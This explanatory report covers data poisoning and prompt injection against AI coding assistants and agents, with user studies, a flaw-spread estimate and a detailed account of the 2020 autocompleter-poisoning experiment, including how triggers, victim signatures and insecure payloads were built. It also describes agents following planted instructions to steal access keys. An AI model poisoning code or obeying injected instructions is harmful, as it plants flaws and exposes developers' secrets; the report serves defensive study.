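# Data poisoning and prompt manipulation of AI coding assistants

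## How coding assistants work and where an attacker can interfere

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests, writes or changes code. The simplest assistants complete the line a developer is typing. The newest take a request in plain English, edit multiple files, run the tests and return the result. All of them use a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text and code to predict what comes next. An attacker who can influence these predictions can influence the resulting code, and there are two broad ways to do so. Training-data poisoning plants material in the data a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Prompt-level manipulation changes the input that an unaltered model receives when it is used.

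The number of people exposed to either has grown quickly. In 2023 GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant, was usually said to have "more than a million programmers". Microsoft (2026), which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, told investors on 29 July 2026 that Copilot had 50 million users, but did not say how many are active each month. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*. Cline, a smaller company, says 11 million developers use its assistant.

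Much of the recent growth is in coding agents, assistants that can also read files, run commands and use other tools by themselves. GitHub tracks them by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can review before merging. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted the first version of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to above 40% over those months.

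The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to *A look back before we look forward* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that runs a yearly survey. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a smaller poll from April 2026, in which 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% a year earlier. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the yearly survey's respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of it through the site itself. The 2026 edition also reworded its question on AI use, so its results are not fully comparable with those of earlier years.

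### From public code to a completion

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given a run of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that might follow. Its makers train it by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a single token is

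−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, regardless of whether the code works or is safe. If nine out of ten training files with a similar context continue with an insecure line, a model that predicts well will give that line a probability of roughly nine in ten. In a poisoning attack, the attacker raises this proportion by adding enough files that continue the same way.

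Code models are usually trained in two stages, which *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes as background to its own attack. The makers first train the model on large collections of open-source code, much of it from public repositories, which store a project's files and their history. They then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it produces code in response to instructions.

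A coding assistant in an editor usually has to write code that fits between the code before the cursor and the code after it. Model developers train for this by splitting a training file into three parts, moving the middle part to the end and marking where the parts join. The model then learns, through ordinary next-token prediction, to write the middle part using the code on both sides.

A code completion is the assistant's proposal for the code that comes next, given the code around the cursor. The prompt is everything the model receives for one request. Tran and colleagues write the prompt as P, which consists of an instruction i and the developer's code c, and the completion as m(P), where m is the model. For autocompletion, the developer normally writes only c, and the instruction comes from a fixed template in the assistant's software.

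### What an agent adds

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model's output may be a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, searching the web or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the developer steps in. One instruction from the developer can therefore lead to a very long prompt written mostly by other people.

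Some of that text comes from instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which sit in a project or folder and give the agent standing guidance on how to build, test and format the code. Other text comes from outside services, which many agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The publisher of each tool writes a plain-language description of what it does, and that description also goes into the prompt.

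A model processes instructions and data through the same neural network as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. Training can teach it to give more weight to the developer's words than to a web page's, but this learned tendency can fail. A prompt injection occurs when the assistant follows text as an instruction that it was supposed to treat as data. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces this whole class of attacks to the shared processing of instructions and data. Other forms of prompt-level manipulation contain no instructions and instead surround the cursor with code that makes an insecure continuation likely.

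Maloyan and Namiot divide the history of assistants into code completion (2020 to 2022), chat (2022 to 2024) and agents (since 2024). They hold that attackers could do little to the first generation beyond poisoning training data and manipulating output. That seems too narrow, because early completion prompts already contained comments and code that someone other than the developer might have written. Agents take in more outside text, and a bad output can now be a command as well as a line of code.

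### One request, and who can write to its inputs

Suppose a developer working on a web shop types the first line of a function that looks up a customer by name, then pauses. The assistant works inside the editor through an add-on called an extension. The extension gathers the code on both sides of the cursor, perhaps adds passages from related files, fits all of it into the template and sends it to the model. It then shows the completion in grey, and the developer presses a key to accept it. The completion is now ordinary code, which may go into a public repository and then into the training data of a later model.

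With an agent, the developer might instead ask for a customer search page. The agent reads the instruction file, searches the project, opens the bug report that asked for the page, looks up the documentation of a database library, installs a package and runs the tests. Each step adds an input that somebody controls.

| Input | Who can write to it | What a change there affects |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | Anyone with an account | The training data of later models, and the prompt of anyone who works on a copy |
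| Published model weights | Anyone who uploads a model | The model itself |
| User feedback | Any user, where the maker trains on feedback | Later versions of the model |
| Editor extension | Its maker, or whoever obtains the maker's publishing credentials | The entire prompt, and the developer's machine |
| Project files, including instruction files | Contributors, and the authors of any code copied in | The prompt |
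| Bug reports, web pages, tool descriptions and tool output | Anyone who can post a report, put up a page or publish a tool | The prompt of an agent |
| Package registries | Anyone who registers a package | The software the agent installs, and the prompt when the agent reads the package's files |

Few of these require breaking into anything. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they need, and the lowest rank needs only the ability to place content in repositories or on web pages. Attackers in the next rank can publish a tool or an extension. Of the four extension systems the survey compares, only GitHub Copilot's had a review before publication. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also lets users upload altered copies of well-known models. Tran and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads such a copy and advertises it as secure.

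The editor extension assembles the prompt and runs with the developer's own permissions. Maloyan and Namiot assume that an attacker cannot change the assistant's built-in instructions. That assumption fails if the attacker gains the ability to publish the maker's software. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised access token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The software supply chain consists of the packages, extensions, registries, build systems and accounts through which code reaches its users. Attackers targeted it long before coding assistants existed.

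### Changing the model or changing its input

In the notation above, a completion is m(P), and the rest of this report relies on the distinction between attacks that change the model m and attacks that change the prompt P. Poisoning replaces m with a different model, so the attack can work even when P is innocent. Prompt-level manipulation changes P and leaves m as its makers released it. A poisoned model carries the planted behaviour to everyone who uses it, in every project, until someone retrains or withdraws it. A manipulated prompt affects only the requests that contain the planted text, and the effect normally ends when the text is removed, unless the assistant has already written it into a file or run a command. The same text can serve both purposes. For example, a comment in a public repository may enter both a model's training set and an agent's prompt.

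An attacker can change the model m in two ways. In training-data poisoning, the attacker contributes material that the model's makers may or may not collect. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly, usually by fine-tuning a freely available model, and distributes the altered copy. Model poisoning gives the attacker far more control but reaches only the people who choose that copy.

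A poisoned model that always wrote bad code would soon lose its users, so most attackers tie the behaviour to a trigger, a feature of the prompt that activates it. The trigger might be a particular word, the name of a library or, in the attack by Tran and colleagues, the formatting style of the developer's code. The payload, which some papers call the bait, is the insecure code the attacker wants the assistant to suggest.

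### A flaw in a single line

A payload can be very small. The function in the web shop has to ask a database for a customer whose name a visitor has typed into a form. Here is an unsafe way to write it in Python:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

And a safe one:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines return the same customer when the visitor enters an ordinary name. The unsafe line inserts the visitor's text directly into the database command, so a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by database language can change what the command does, and perhaps read or delete the whole table. The safe line sends the name separately from the command, and the database treats the name only as a value. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language the command is written in. As in prompt injection,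 a machine treats data as instructions, but language models have no equivalent of the question mark that reliably separates the two in a database command.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The catalogue is hierarchical, and Tran and colleagues count nine narrower entries under CWE-20, improper input validation, so a result "for CWE-20" can cover quite different mistakes.

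Static analysis automatically checks code for known kinds of flaw without running it. CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub that many of the studies use, can follow a value through a program. In the unsafe line, it would trace `name` from the web form to the database command and report that nothing made it harmless on the way. CodeQL can only report patterns that someone has defined, so it can miss flaws in unfamiliar forms. This affects research as well as defence. Tran and colleagues sorted about 120,000 generated scripts into vulnerable and secure by whether CodeQL flagged them, and "secure" in such a data set means only that one tool found none of the flaws it checks for.

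### Insecure code without an attacker

Assistants write lines like the unsafe one without being asked to, because such lines are common in public code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested Copilot on 89 programming scenarios in which a serious flaw was possible, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* from the security company Veracode tested more than 100 language models on 80 tasks and found a flaw in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models did no better than others. The two figures do not show a trend, because the tasks and checks differed, and Veracode's predates the leading models of late 2026. Both studies chose tasks where mistakes are easy to make, so their figures do not describe code in general. Neither figure measures how much of such code developers accept.

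Figures of this kind are vulnerability rates, which give the share of completions on security-sensitive test tasks that contain the flaw being tested for. Studies of attacks more often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim as each study defines it. If the aim is only for a flaw to appear, some of the successes would have happened without the attack, so the success rate means little unless it is compared with the same model's vulnerability rate on the same tasks before the attack. That baseline can be low for any one flaw even where the overall vulnerability rate is high. Tran and colleagues found in preliminary tests that unmodified models did not reliably produce vulnerable code, and they had to build a large training set to make a chosen flaw appear on cue.

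## What developers do with insecure suggestions, and what scale adds

An insecure suggestion does no harm until a developer accepts it, so an attack's effect depends on the developer as well as the model. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied this most directly. The researchers surveyed programmers about their trust in coding assistants, then watched professional developers work with assistants that had been secretly poisoned for the study.

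### Developers with poisoned tools

The survey had 238 valid responses. Nine in ten came from students, although 83% of respondents had done paid programming work. Oh and colleagues distinguished completion tools, which continue what the developer is typing, from generation tools, which write a whole snippet from an English description. About 51% of respondents often or always trusted completion tools, compared with 12% for generation tools. Most completion users relied on IntelliSense, an editor feature best known for listing the names and parameters available at the cursor, so some of this trust was probably in an older, more predictable technology.

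Respondents who distrusted the tools mainly complained that the code was wrong or did not fit their needs, and only three cited security. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 92% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. The survey included two short pieces of vulnerable code, and only 20 of the 238 respondents found the flaw in both.

For the laboratory study, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 developers from three companies. The developers had an average of ten years of programming experience, and twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten received a completion tool, ten a generation tool and ten no assistant. Both tools ran on CodeGen, a freely available model with 6.1 billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on insecure examples. The trigger for each task was a name or phrase that anyone doing the task would naturally type.

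Each developer wrote three short Python programs. The first encrypted social security numbers. For this program, the poisoned model suggested a fixed key written into the code, which anyone who obtains the code can read, and an outdated encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. The second looked up students in a database, and the suggested query was open to SQL injection, like the unsafe line in the web shop. The third found a website's internet address by calling a system command, and the suggested code let whoever supplied the website's name add their own commands, a flaw known as OS command injection.

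The table shows how many developers submitted code with each flaw and, in brackets, how many of them took the flaw from the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw in the submitted code | Generation tool | Completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
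| OS command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Across the four types of flaw, the generation group submitted 34 flaws out of a possible 40, the completion group 24 out of 40, and the group without an assistant 16 out of 38. The last maximum is lower because one developer in that group failed the encryption task, so two types of flaw were counted for nine developers instead of ten. All but one of the generation group's 34 flaws came from the poisoned model.

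The SQL results show why a baseline matters. Nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote a vulnerable query, so the poisoned tool did not raise the rate. An attacker would still benefit, because flaws from one model are more likely to share a form the attacker knows.

Developers in the generation group usually typed a short request, skimmed the logic of the answer and checked that it ran. If the output looked right, they submitted it. Four were not confident that they understood the code. One security specialist in the completion group said he was "so rushed to finish the solution" that he had no time for secure coding. He had started with a sound encryption mode, but hit an unrelated error and accepted the tool's weak mode while trying to clear the error. Another specialist tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and used the fixed key instead. One of the few developers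 who rejected suggestions did so because he doubted that the tool worked, not because of security concerns.

The completion tool did less damage largely because most of its users began by searching the web, and pasting in a complete piece of code did not trigger suggestions. The web also had good examples for the encryption task. Four developers in the no-assistant group found the same page, which used a random key and a sound encryption mode. Security expertise did not reliably protect developers. Among those using the completion tool, all six non-specialists chose a sound mode, but only one of the four specialists did.

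These groups were very small, and the developers were paid $12 to work on tasks unrelated to their jobs. Nobody used an unpoisoned assistant, so the comparison with the no-assistant group mixes the effect of poisoning with the effect of having an assistant at all. An unpoisoned CodeGen might well have suggested a vulnerable query too.

Two newer studies had similar results. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tampered with ChatGPT in two ways. In one version, they changed the account's Custom Instructions, text that ChatGPT adds to every prompt. In the other, a malicious browser extension replaced ChatGPT's code with code from a second model. Seven of eight participants missed the planted flaws in the first version, and 10 of 13 missed them in the second. Most participants were graduate students with formal security training. Two noticed something odd, but neither suspected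 an attack. Participants who had considered that the output might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws, though a correlation among 21 people is weak evidence.

Warnings do not always stop developers from accepting insecure suggestions. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelance developers a manipulated assistant that recommended MD5, an outdated method, for storing passwords. Of those who were told the recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak implementation, often with confidence in their choice.

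### Developers with ordinary assistants

In the best-known study of unpoisoned tools, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 participants access to an early OpenAI code model and had 14 others work without it. About 85% were students. On an encryption task, 21% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without. On a database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. There was no clear difference on a C programming task.

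Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure on average, even though they often wrote less secure ones. On a task about restricting file access, those who wrote insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure ones.

The study's statistical evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the regressions that control for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect does not pass the corrected significance threshold on any of the five tasks, and the pooled effect narrowly misses the usual cut-off (p = 0.056). Baselines also vary widely between studies. In Perry and colleagues' study, 7% of unassisted participants wrote an injectable query, compared with 90% in Oh and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were "security-related",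 while Oh and colleagues did not disclose their research purpose.

Two later studies did not find that ordinary assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 freelance and other developers to build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among those whose programs worked, security scores averaged 2.07 out of five with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant. The rate of insecure password storage was 40% without AI and 19% with it, and the rate of SQL injection was 21% without AI and about 11% with it.

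Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, also found no significant effect on security when 44 professionals worked with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, but none of the programs was fully secure in either condition.

These results count against the idea that using an assistant is dangerous in itself, but they are less reassuring about attacks. If Gemini improves password storage, it does so because developers adopt its suggestions, and an attacker also depends on developers adopting them. One participant in Jost and colleagues' study reported trusting Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to judge it.

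Explicit security instructions seem to help. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that freelancers told both to use AI and to store passwords securely scored higher than participants who did not use AI. But developers rarely bring up security themselves. None of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) mentioned it in their first prompts, and only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, even though all 44 knew the researchers would assess it.

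### Reviewing what agents write

The laboratory tasks involved a few lines of code. Coding agents can change many files at once, which makes careful reading harder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. While 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The answers are self-reported, so respondents may overstate how careful they are, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

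*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

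This could be habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. It could also be a reasonable response to better code, since the agents were updated during the year. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and approval rates do not measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. According to earlier work cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), automated agents do a substantial part of the review that does take place, and humans often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently.

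AI reviewers might catch flaws that tired humans miss. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) notes that organisations are already deploying them to cope with the workload. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, concludes that AI can expand the screening of code for defects but that human oversight remains critical.

In a more direct test, Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of their participants' chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code's security. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases where the code used, or might fall back on, an outdated encryption protocol. It added only 42% of the missing checks that confirm a program has reached the intended server. In the harder task, which used a Google login system, it completely overlooked three kinds of missing protection. This version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, and the leading models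 of late 2026 would probably do better.

Whether AI review works against an attacker also depends on how independent the reviewer is from the model that wrote the code. A different model that never receives the planted text has a fair chance of noticing a bad line. A poisoned model may approve its own payload, and an instruction hidden in a project file could reach both the model writing the code and the one reviewing it. Ryu and colleagues similarly point out that developers who rely on AI for everything cannot solve the problem by asking an attacker-controlled assistant to repair the code. None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer catches a deliberately planted flaw.

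### Why scale matters

Inserting a bad line of code into one project can harm that project's users, but altering a model, or the extension that builds its prompts, can reach every developer whose work triggers the planted behaviour. Copilot alone had 50 million users by July 2026. Browser extensions give some idea of what attackers can already do. Ryu and colleagues cite a campaign that turned harmless extensions malicious and affected at least 3.2 million users. Relying on one supplier also helps defenders, because the supplier can withdraw a model or send everyone a clean update. That fixes future suggestions, but flawed code that developers have already accepted stays in their programs until somebody finds it.

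A repeated flaw is also easier to exploit. Attackers normally have to study each program to find its weaknesses, but one who chose the payload already knows the flaw and can develop one method and try it automatically on many targets. Code copied from the web has spread flaws this way before. Perry and colleagues cite a study in which 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets copied from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of these were vulnerable.

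This advantage has limits. Many programs never expose the flawed line to outsiders, and the attacker often cannot tell which private projects contain it. Defenders also benefit from repetition, because a single scanning rule may find every copy. The attacker can respond by varying the flaw. Ryu and colleagues point out that this is easy for someone who controls an account or browser extension, but that a poisoned model's behaviour is fixed once training ends.

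The third reason is that developers' machines often hold passwords and access keys for other systems, such as cloud servers, customer databases and package registries. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 38% worked with production systems and 49% with sensitive data. An agent that follows a planted instruction might read these keys and send them to the attacker without leaving a trace in the code it produces.

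Agents can ask for permission before such steps, but 21% of respondents often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet and outside services. Even among respondents who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

A stolen key can also let the attacker reach many more people. If the key can be used to publish a popular package or extension, the attacker can send altered software to its users, as in the Cline incident.

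### A worked estimate

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let N be the number of affected developers and c the number of security-sensitive completions each receives. Suppose the attack raises the vulnerability rate from v₀ to v₁. Developers accept a share a of completions, and a share s of the accepted flaws survives review and testing. The number of additional flaws that reach users is then

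N × c × (v₁ − v₀) × a × s

The formula uses the rise in the vulnerability rate because some completions would have been flawed without the attack. Code that developers write by hand after rejecting a completion may also be flawed, but this happens with or without the attack, so it cancels out. The formula assumes that developers accept insecure completions as readily as secure ones.

With 10,000 developers, 10 completions each, a rise of 0.51, acceptance of 0.5 and survival of 0.1, the result is

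10,000 × 10 × 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,550 additional flaws

The 0.51 was measured in the 2025 experiment that steered GitHub Copilot through its input, which a later section describes. The other four numbers are assumptions. The next table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developers | 10,000 | 100: about 26 flaws | 1,000,000: 255,000 flaws |
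| Completions each | 10 | 1: 255 flaws | 100: 25,500 flaws |
| Rise in vulnerability rate | 0.51 | 0.05: 250 flaws | 1: 5,000 flaws |
| Acceptance | 0.5 | 0.07: 357 flaws | 0.9: 4,590 flaws |
| Survival of review | 0.1 | 0.01: 255 flaws | 0.8: 20,400 flaws |

The formula is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the result, and the factors with the widest range of plausible values matter most. The number of affected developers has by far the widest range. A planted file in a small project might reach 100 people, while an attack that reached 2% of Copilot's users would affect a million. Increasing the strength of the attack matters less, since even a perfect attack on code that was previously always safe would not quite double the estimate.

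Studies give some evidence about how often developers accept suggestions, but they measure different things. Developers adopted about 57% of Gemini's suggestions in the study by Jost and colleagues. In the study by Perry and colleagues, participants with no security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, while those with some experience copied 7%. In the laboratory study by Oh and colleagues, the generation group took 33 of the 40 possible flaws from the poisoned tool. The range for survival is mostly guesswork because none of these studies followed planted flaws through a company's normal reviews, scans and tests.

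With the same attack on the same 10,000 developers, raising the two human factors, acceptance and survival, from their low to their high values increases the estimated number of flaws from about 36 to about 36,700.

Using averages may also understate the problem. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. If the same is true of code, the developers who accept the most suggestions may also check them the least. Suppose half of developers accept 90% of completions and miss 19% of the flaws in them, while the other half accept 10% and miss 1%. The average acceptance rate is still 50% and the average miss rate is still 10%, but the number of additional flaws rises from 2,550 to 4,386.

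Somebody still has to find and exploit a shipped flaw before it leads to a break-in. The estimate also leaves out commands that agents run, which take effect before anyone reviews the code. Compromising one machine that holds the right access key could do more harm than hundreds of flawed programs.

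## The 2020 experiment that poisoned an autocompleter

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) was the first full demonstration that an attacker could poison a coding assistant. Schuster and colleagues released it in 2020 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. In other attacks on code models from before or around that time, the attacker had to alter the code that the model was reading. This attack changed what a model suggested in other people's code without the attacker touching that code.

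The researchers trained two autocompleters of the kind then in commercial use, each in 15 hours or less on a single graphics card. One used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with a little over 100 million parameters. The other used Pythia, a smaller design from Microsoft's IntelliCode extension. GPT-2 could predict any token, while Pythia predicted only names that follow a dot, such as a library's setting. Both learned from 2,800 popular Python repositories on GitHub.

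### Three bad suggestions

The researchers looked for places where a programmer has to pick one option from a short list and where a dangerous option looks ordinary. Encryption offers a good example:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

AES, a standard cipher, encrypts data in small blocks, and the programmer has to choose a mode for handling them. CBC mode mixes each block with the previous encrypted block, which hides repetition. The payload was ECB, which encrypts every block separately, so an eavesdropper can see repeated patterns in the data without the key.

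Another payload was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. An attacker positioned between the two ends of an SSLv3 connection can steal login credentials. The most common choice in Python was `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which, despite its name, refuses SSLv3 and uses the newer TLS protocol. A programmer used to seeing that name may not notice when the autocompleter suggests `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` instead.

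The last payload was a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key. Programs often create the key by running the password through a scrambling function many times, which barely slows the legitimate user but multiplies the work of an attacker trying millions of likely passwords. The guidance that Schuster and colleagues cite recommended at least 1,000 iterations. If a program uses only one, each guess takes the attacker a thousandth as much computation.

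### Making the poisoned files

The trigger in each case was the point in the code where the programmer makes the choice, because the attacker cannot add anything to a victim's code.

To make the poisoned files, the researchers searched public repositories for real lines of code that choose an option, such as an encryption mode. They inserted one of these lines into each of a random set of ordinary files, replacing the original option with the payload, such as ECB. Most attacks used 800 of these files. A model trained on the ECB files lowers its loss by giving ECB a higher probability wherever the code calls for an encryption mode. For ECB and SSLv3, the researchers could add another 800 files that used the same library in other ways, so that the model would still predict the library's other options correctly.

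The files had to be valid Python, because broken syntax would be easy to spot, but they did not have to work, since nobody runs training files.

In the data-poisoning version, the attacker puts the files in a repository that the assistant's maker will collect. Makers usually chose repositories by GitHub stars, and about 600 stars were enough to enter the top 5,000 for Python. Several websites sold stars. In the model-poisoning version, the attacker swaps in weights fine-tuned on the files, which requires access to something like the editor extension or the training server. Schuster and colleagues point out that development teams review code line by line but typically don't track the history of a model's weights, so altered weights may attract less attention than a malicious line of code.

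### Aiming at one victim

Schuster and colleagues also built a targeted attack, in which the autocompleter gives the bad advice in only one repository. The attacker needs a signature, which is text that appears in many of the victim's files and almost nowhere else. The signature has to be near the top of each file because these models read only the code before the cursor.

To find a signature, the attacker lists every name, and every passage of up to five lines, in the first 15% of each of the victim's files, and discards any that also appear in a random sample of other people's files. The attacker then picks the candidate that covers the most files, then the one that covers the most of the remaining files, and so on until no candidate would add more than three files. Two module names together covered 77% of the files in vj4, a platform for programming contests. In Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning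 library, a line with the author's email address covered 92%. Neither signature appeared in any of 1,000 files from other repositories. A company's copyright notice would work the same way.

The attacker then makes two sets of files. Those with the signature choose the payload, and similar files without it choose the secure option. To predict both sets well, the model has to learn something close to

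p(ECB | trigger and signature) ≈ 1
p(ECB | trigger without signature) ≈ 0

One test case was basicRAT, a small research tool for controlling a computer remotely. Its signature was a standard line declaring the file's text encoding, followed by a blank line and an empty comment. Only 0.1% of other repositories had this pattern, and only 2% of repositories chose an AES mode. If the two are independent, the attack would affect about 2 in every 100,000 other repositories (0.001 × 0.02).

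Before the attack, GPT-2 gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8% at the line that chooses the encryption mode. After model poisoning, ECB's probability was 100.0%. In four unrelated files that choose an encryption mode, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, so the attack made the model's suggestions slightly safer for developers who weren't targeted.

### What happened to the suggestions

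In a larger test, the researchers inserted triggers into real files and counted how often the payload was the model's top suggestion. Before poisoning, the rate was at most 3.7% for any payload. The table gives the rates after poisoning. In the targeted columns, the first figure is for the victim's files and the second is for other people's.

| Model and payload | Untargeted, model poisoning | Untargeted, data poisoning | Targeted, model poisoning | Targeted, data poisoning |
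|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 100% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| GPT-2, too few iterations | 100% | 77.4% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 0% | 27.3% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 39.5% | 58.2% / 3.3% | 96.7% / 11.7% |

The best-known result is for ECB in GPT-2 under model poisoning. Some accounts give the rise as 0% to 60% in the victim's repository and 0% to 75% in the untargeted attack. The figures in the final USENIX version are higher, at 73.6% and 100% respectively.

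On GPT-2, precise targeting worked only for an attacker who could change the weights. With data poisoning, ECB became the top suggestion in about half of the victims' files but also in 22% of everyone else's, where it had never been the top suggestion before. An attacker who can only contribute files would therefore spread the flaw well beyond the victim, making somebody more likely to notice. Data poisoning also took far more poison, with 3,000 files that each repeated the signature 11 times and 3,000 files without it.

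The results for Pythia are uneven. The ECB attack mostly failed, although ECB appeared more often among the top five suggestions. The SSLv3 result is high, at 96.7%, but it may depend heavily on which repositories the researchers happened to draw, because the targeted data-poisoning test had only three victim repositories for each payload. Pythia has no row for iterations because it does not predict numbers.

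A maker who checked only the model's general quality would have seen little wrong. The researchers measured how often the code's real continuation was among the top five suggestions. Data poisoning left this figure essentially unchanged, at about 93% for GPT-2 and 89% for Pythia, and model poisoning lowered it by at most two percentage points. A narrower test could have raised suspicion, because after one of the data-poisoning attacks, the accuracy of GPT-2's top suggestion for the other options in the encryption library fell from 21% to zero.

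### The first tests of defences

Some of the poison was easy to recognise. The targeted attacks used up to three near-identical copies of each file, and a filter could look for these or for a signature that occurs exactly 11 times. But an attacker who knows about the filter can vary both. Removing unusually large repositories would not help much either. The 800 files came to about 180,000 lines, more than most repositories contain, but removing all repositories of that size would also remove about 42% of the training code.

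A very confident suggestion is not a reliable sign of poisoning either, because clean models are close to 100% confident about common lines. In a small trial, the researchers kept the poisoned model's confidence in the payload at around 50% by mixing secure examples into the poison.

They then tested two detectors that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. Both use the model's internal representation of each file, a long list of numbers that the model computes on the way to a prediction. Activation clustering sorts these lists into two groups and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral-signature method finds the direction v in which the lists vary most and gives each file x a score for how far it lies along that direction:

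score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

Here r(x) is the file's representation and r̄ is the average over all files. The detector removes files with high scores, on the theory that poisoned files differ from the rest in a consistent way.

Schuster and colleagues set up both detectors using the attacker's own poisoned files, an unrealistic advantage for the defender. Each range below covers four attacks, one targeted and one untargeted for each payload (ECB and SSLv3).

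| Detector and model | Poisoned files caught | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, GPT-2 | 73% to 92% | 41% to 81% |
| Activation clustering, Pythia | almost 100% | 34% to 88% |
| Spectral signatures, GPT-2 | 43% to 83% | 49% to 90% |
| Spectral signatures, Pythia | 39% to 100% | 18% to 55% |

The false alarms make both detectors impractical. Suppose 800 poisoned files are hidden among 100,000 clean ones. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 17.8%, the maker would throw away 17,800 clean files to get rid of the 800.

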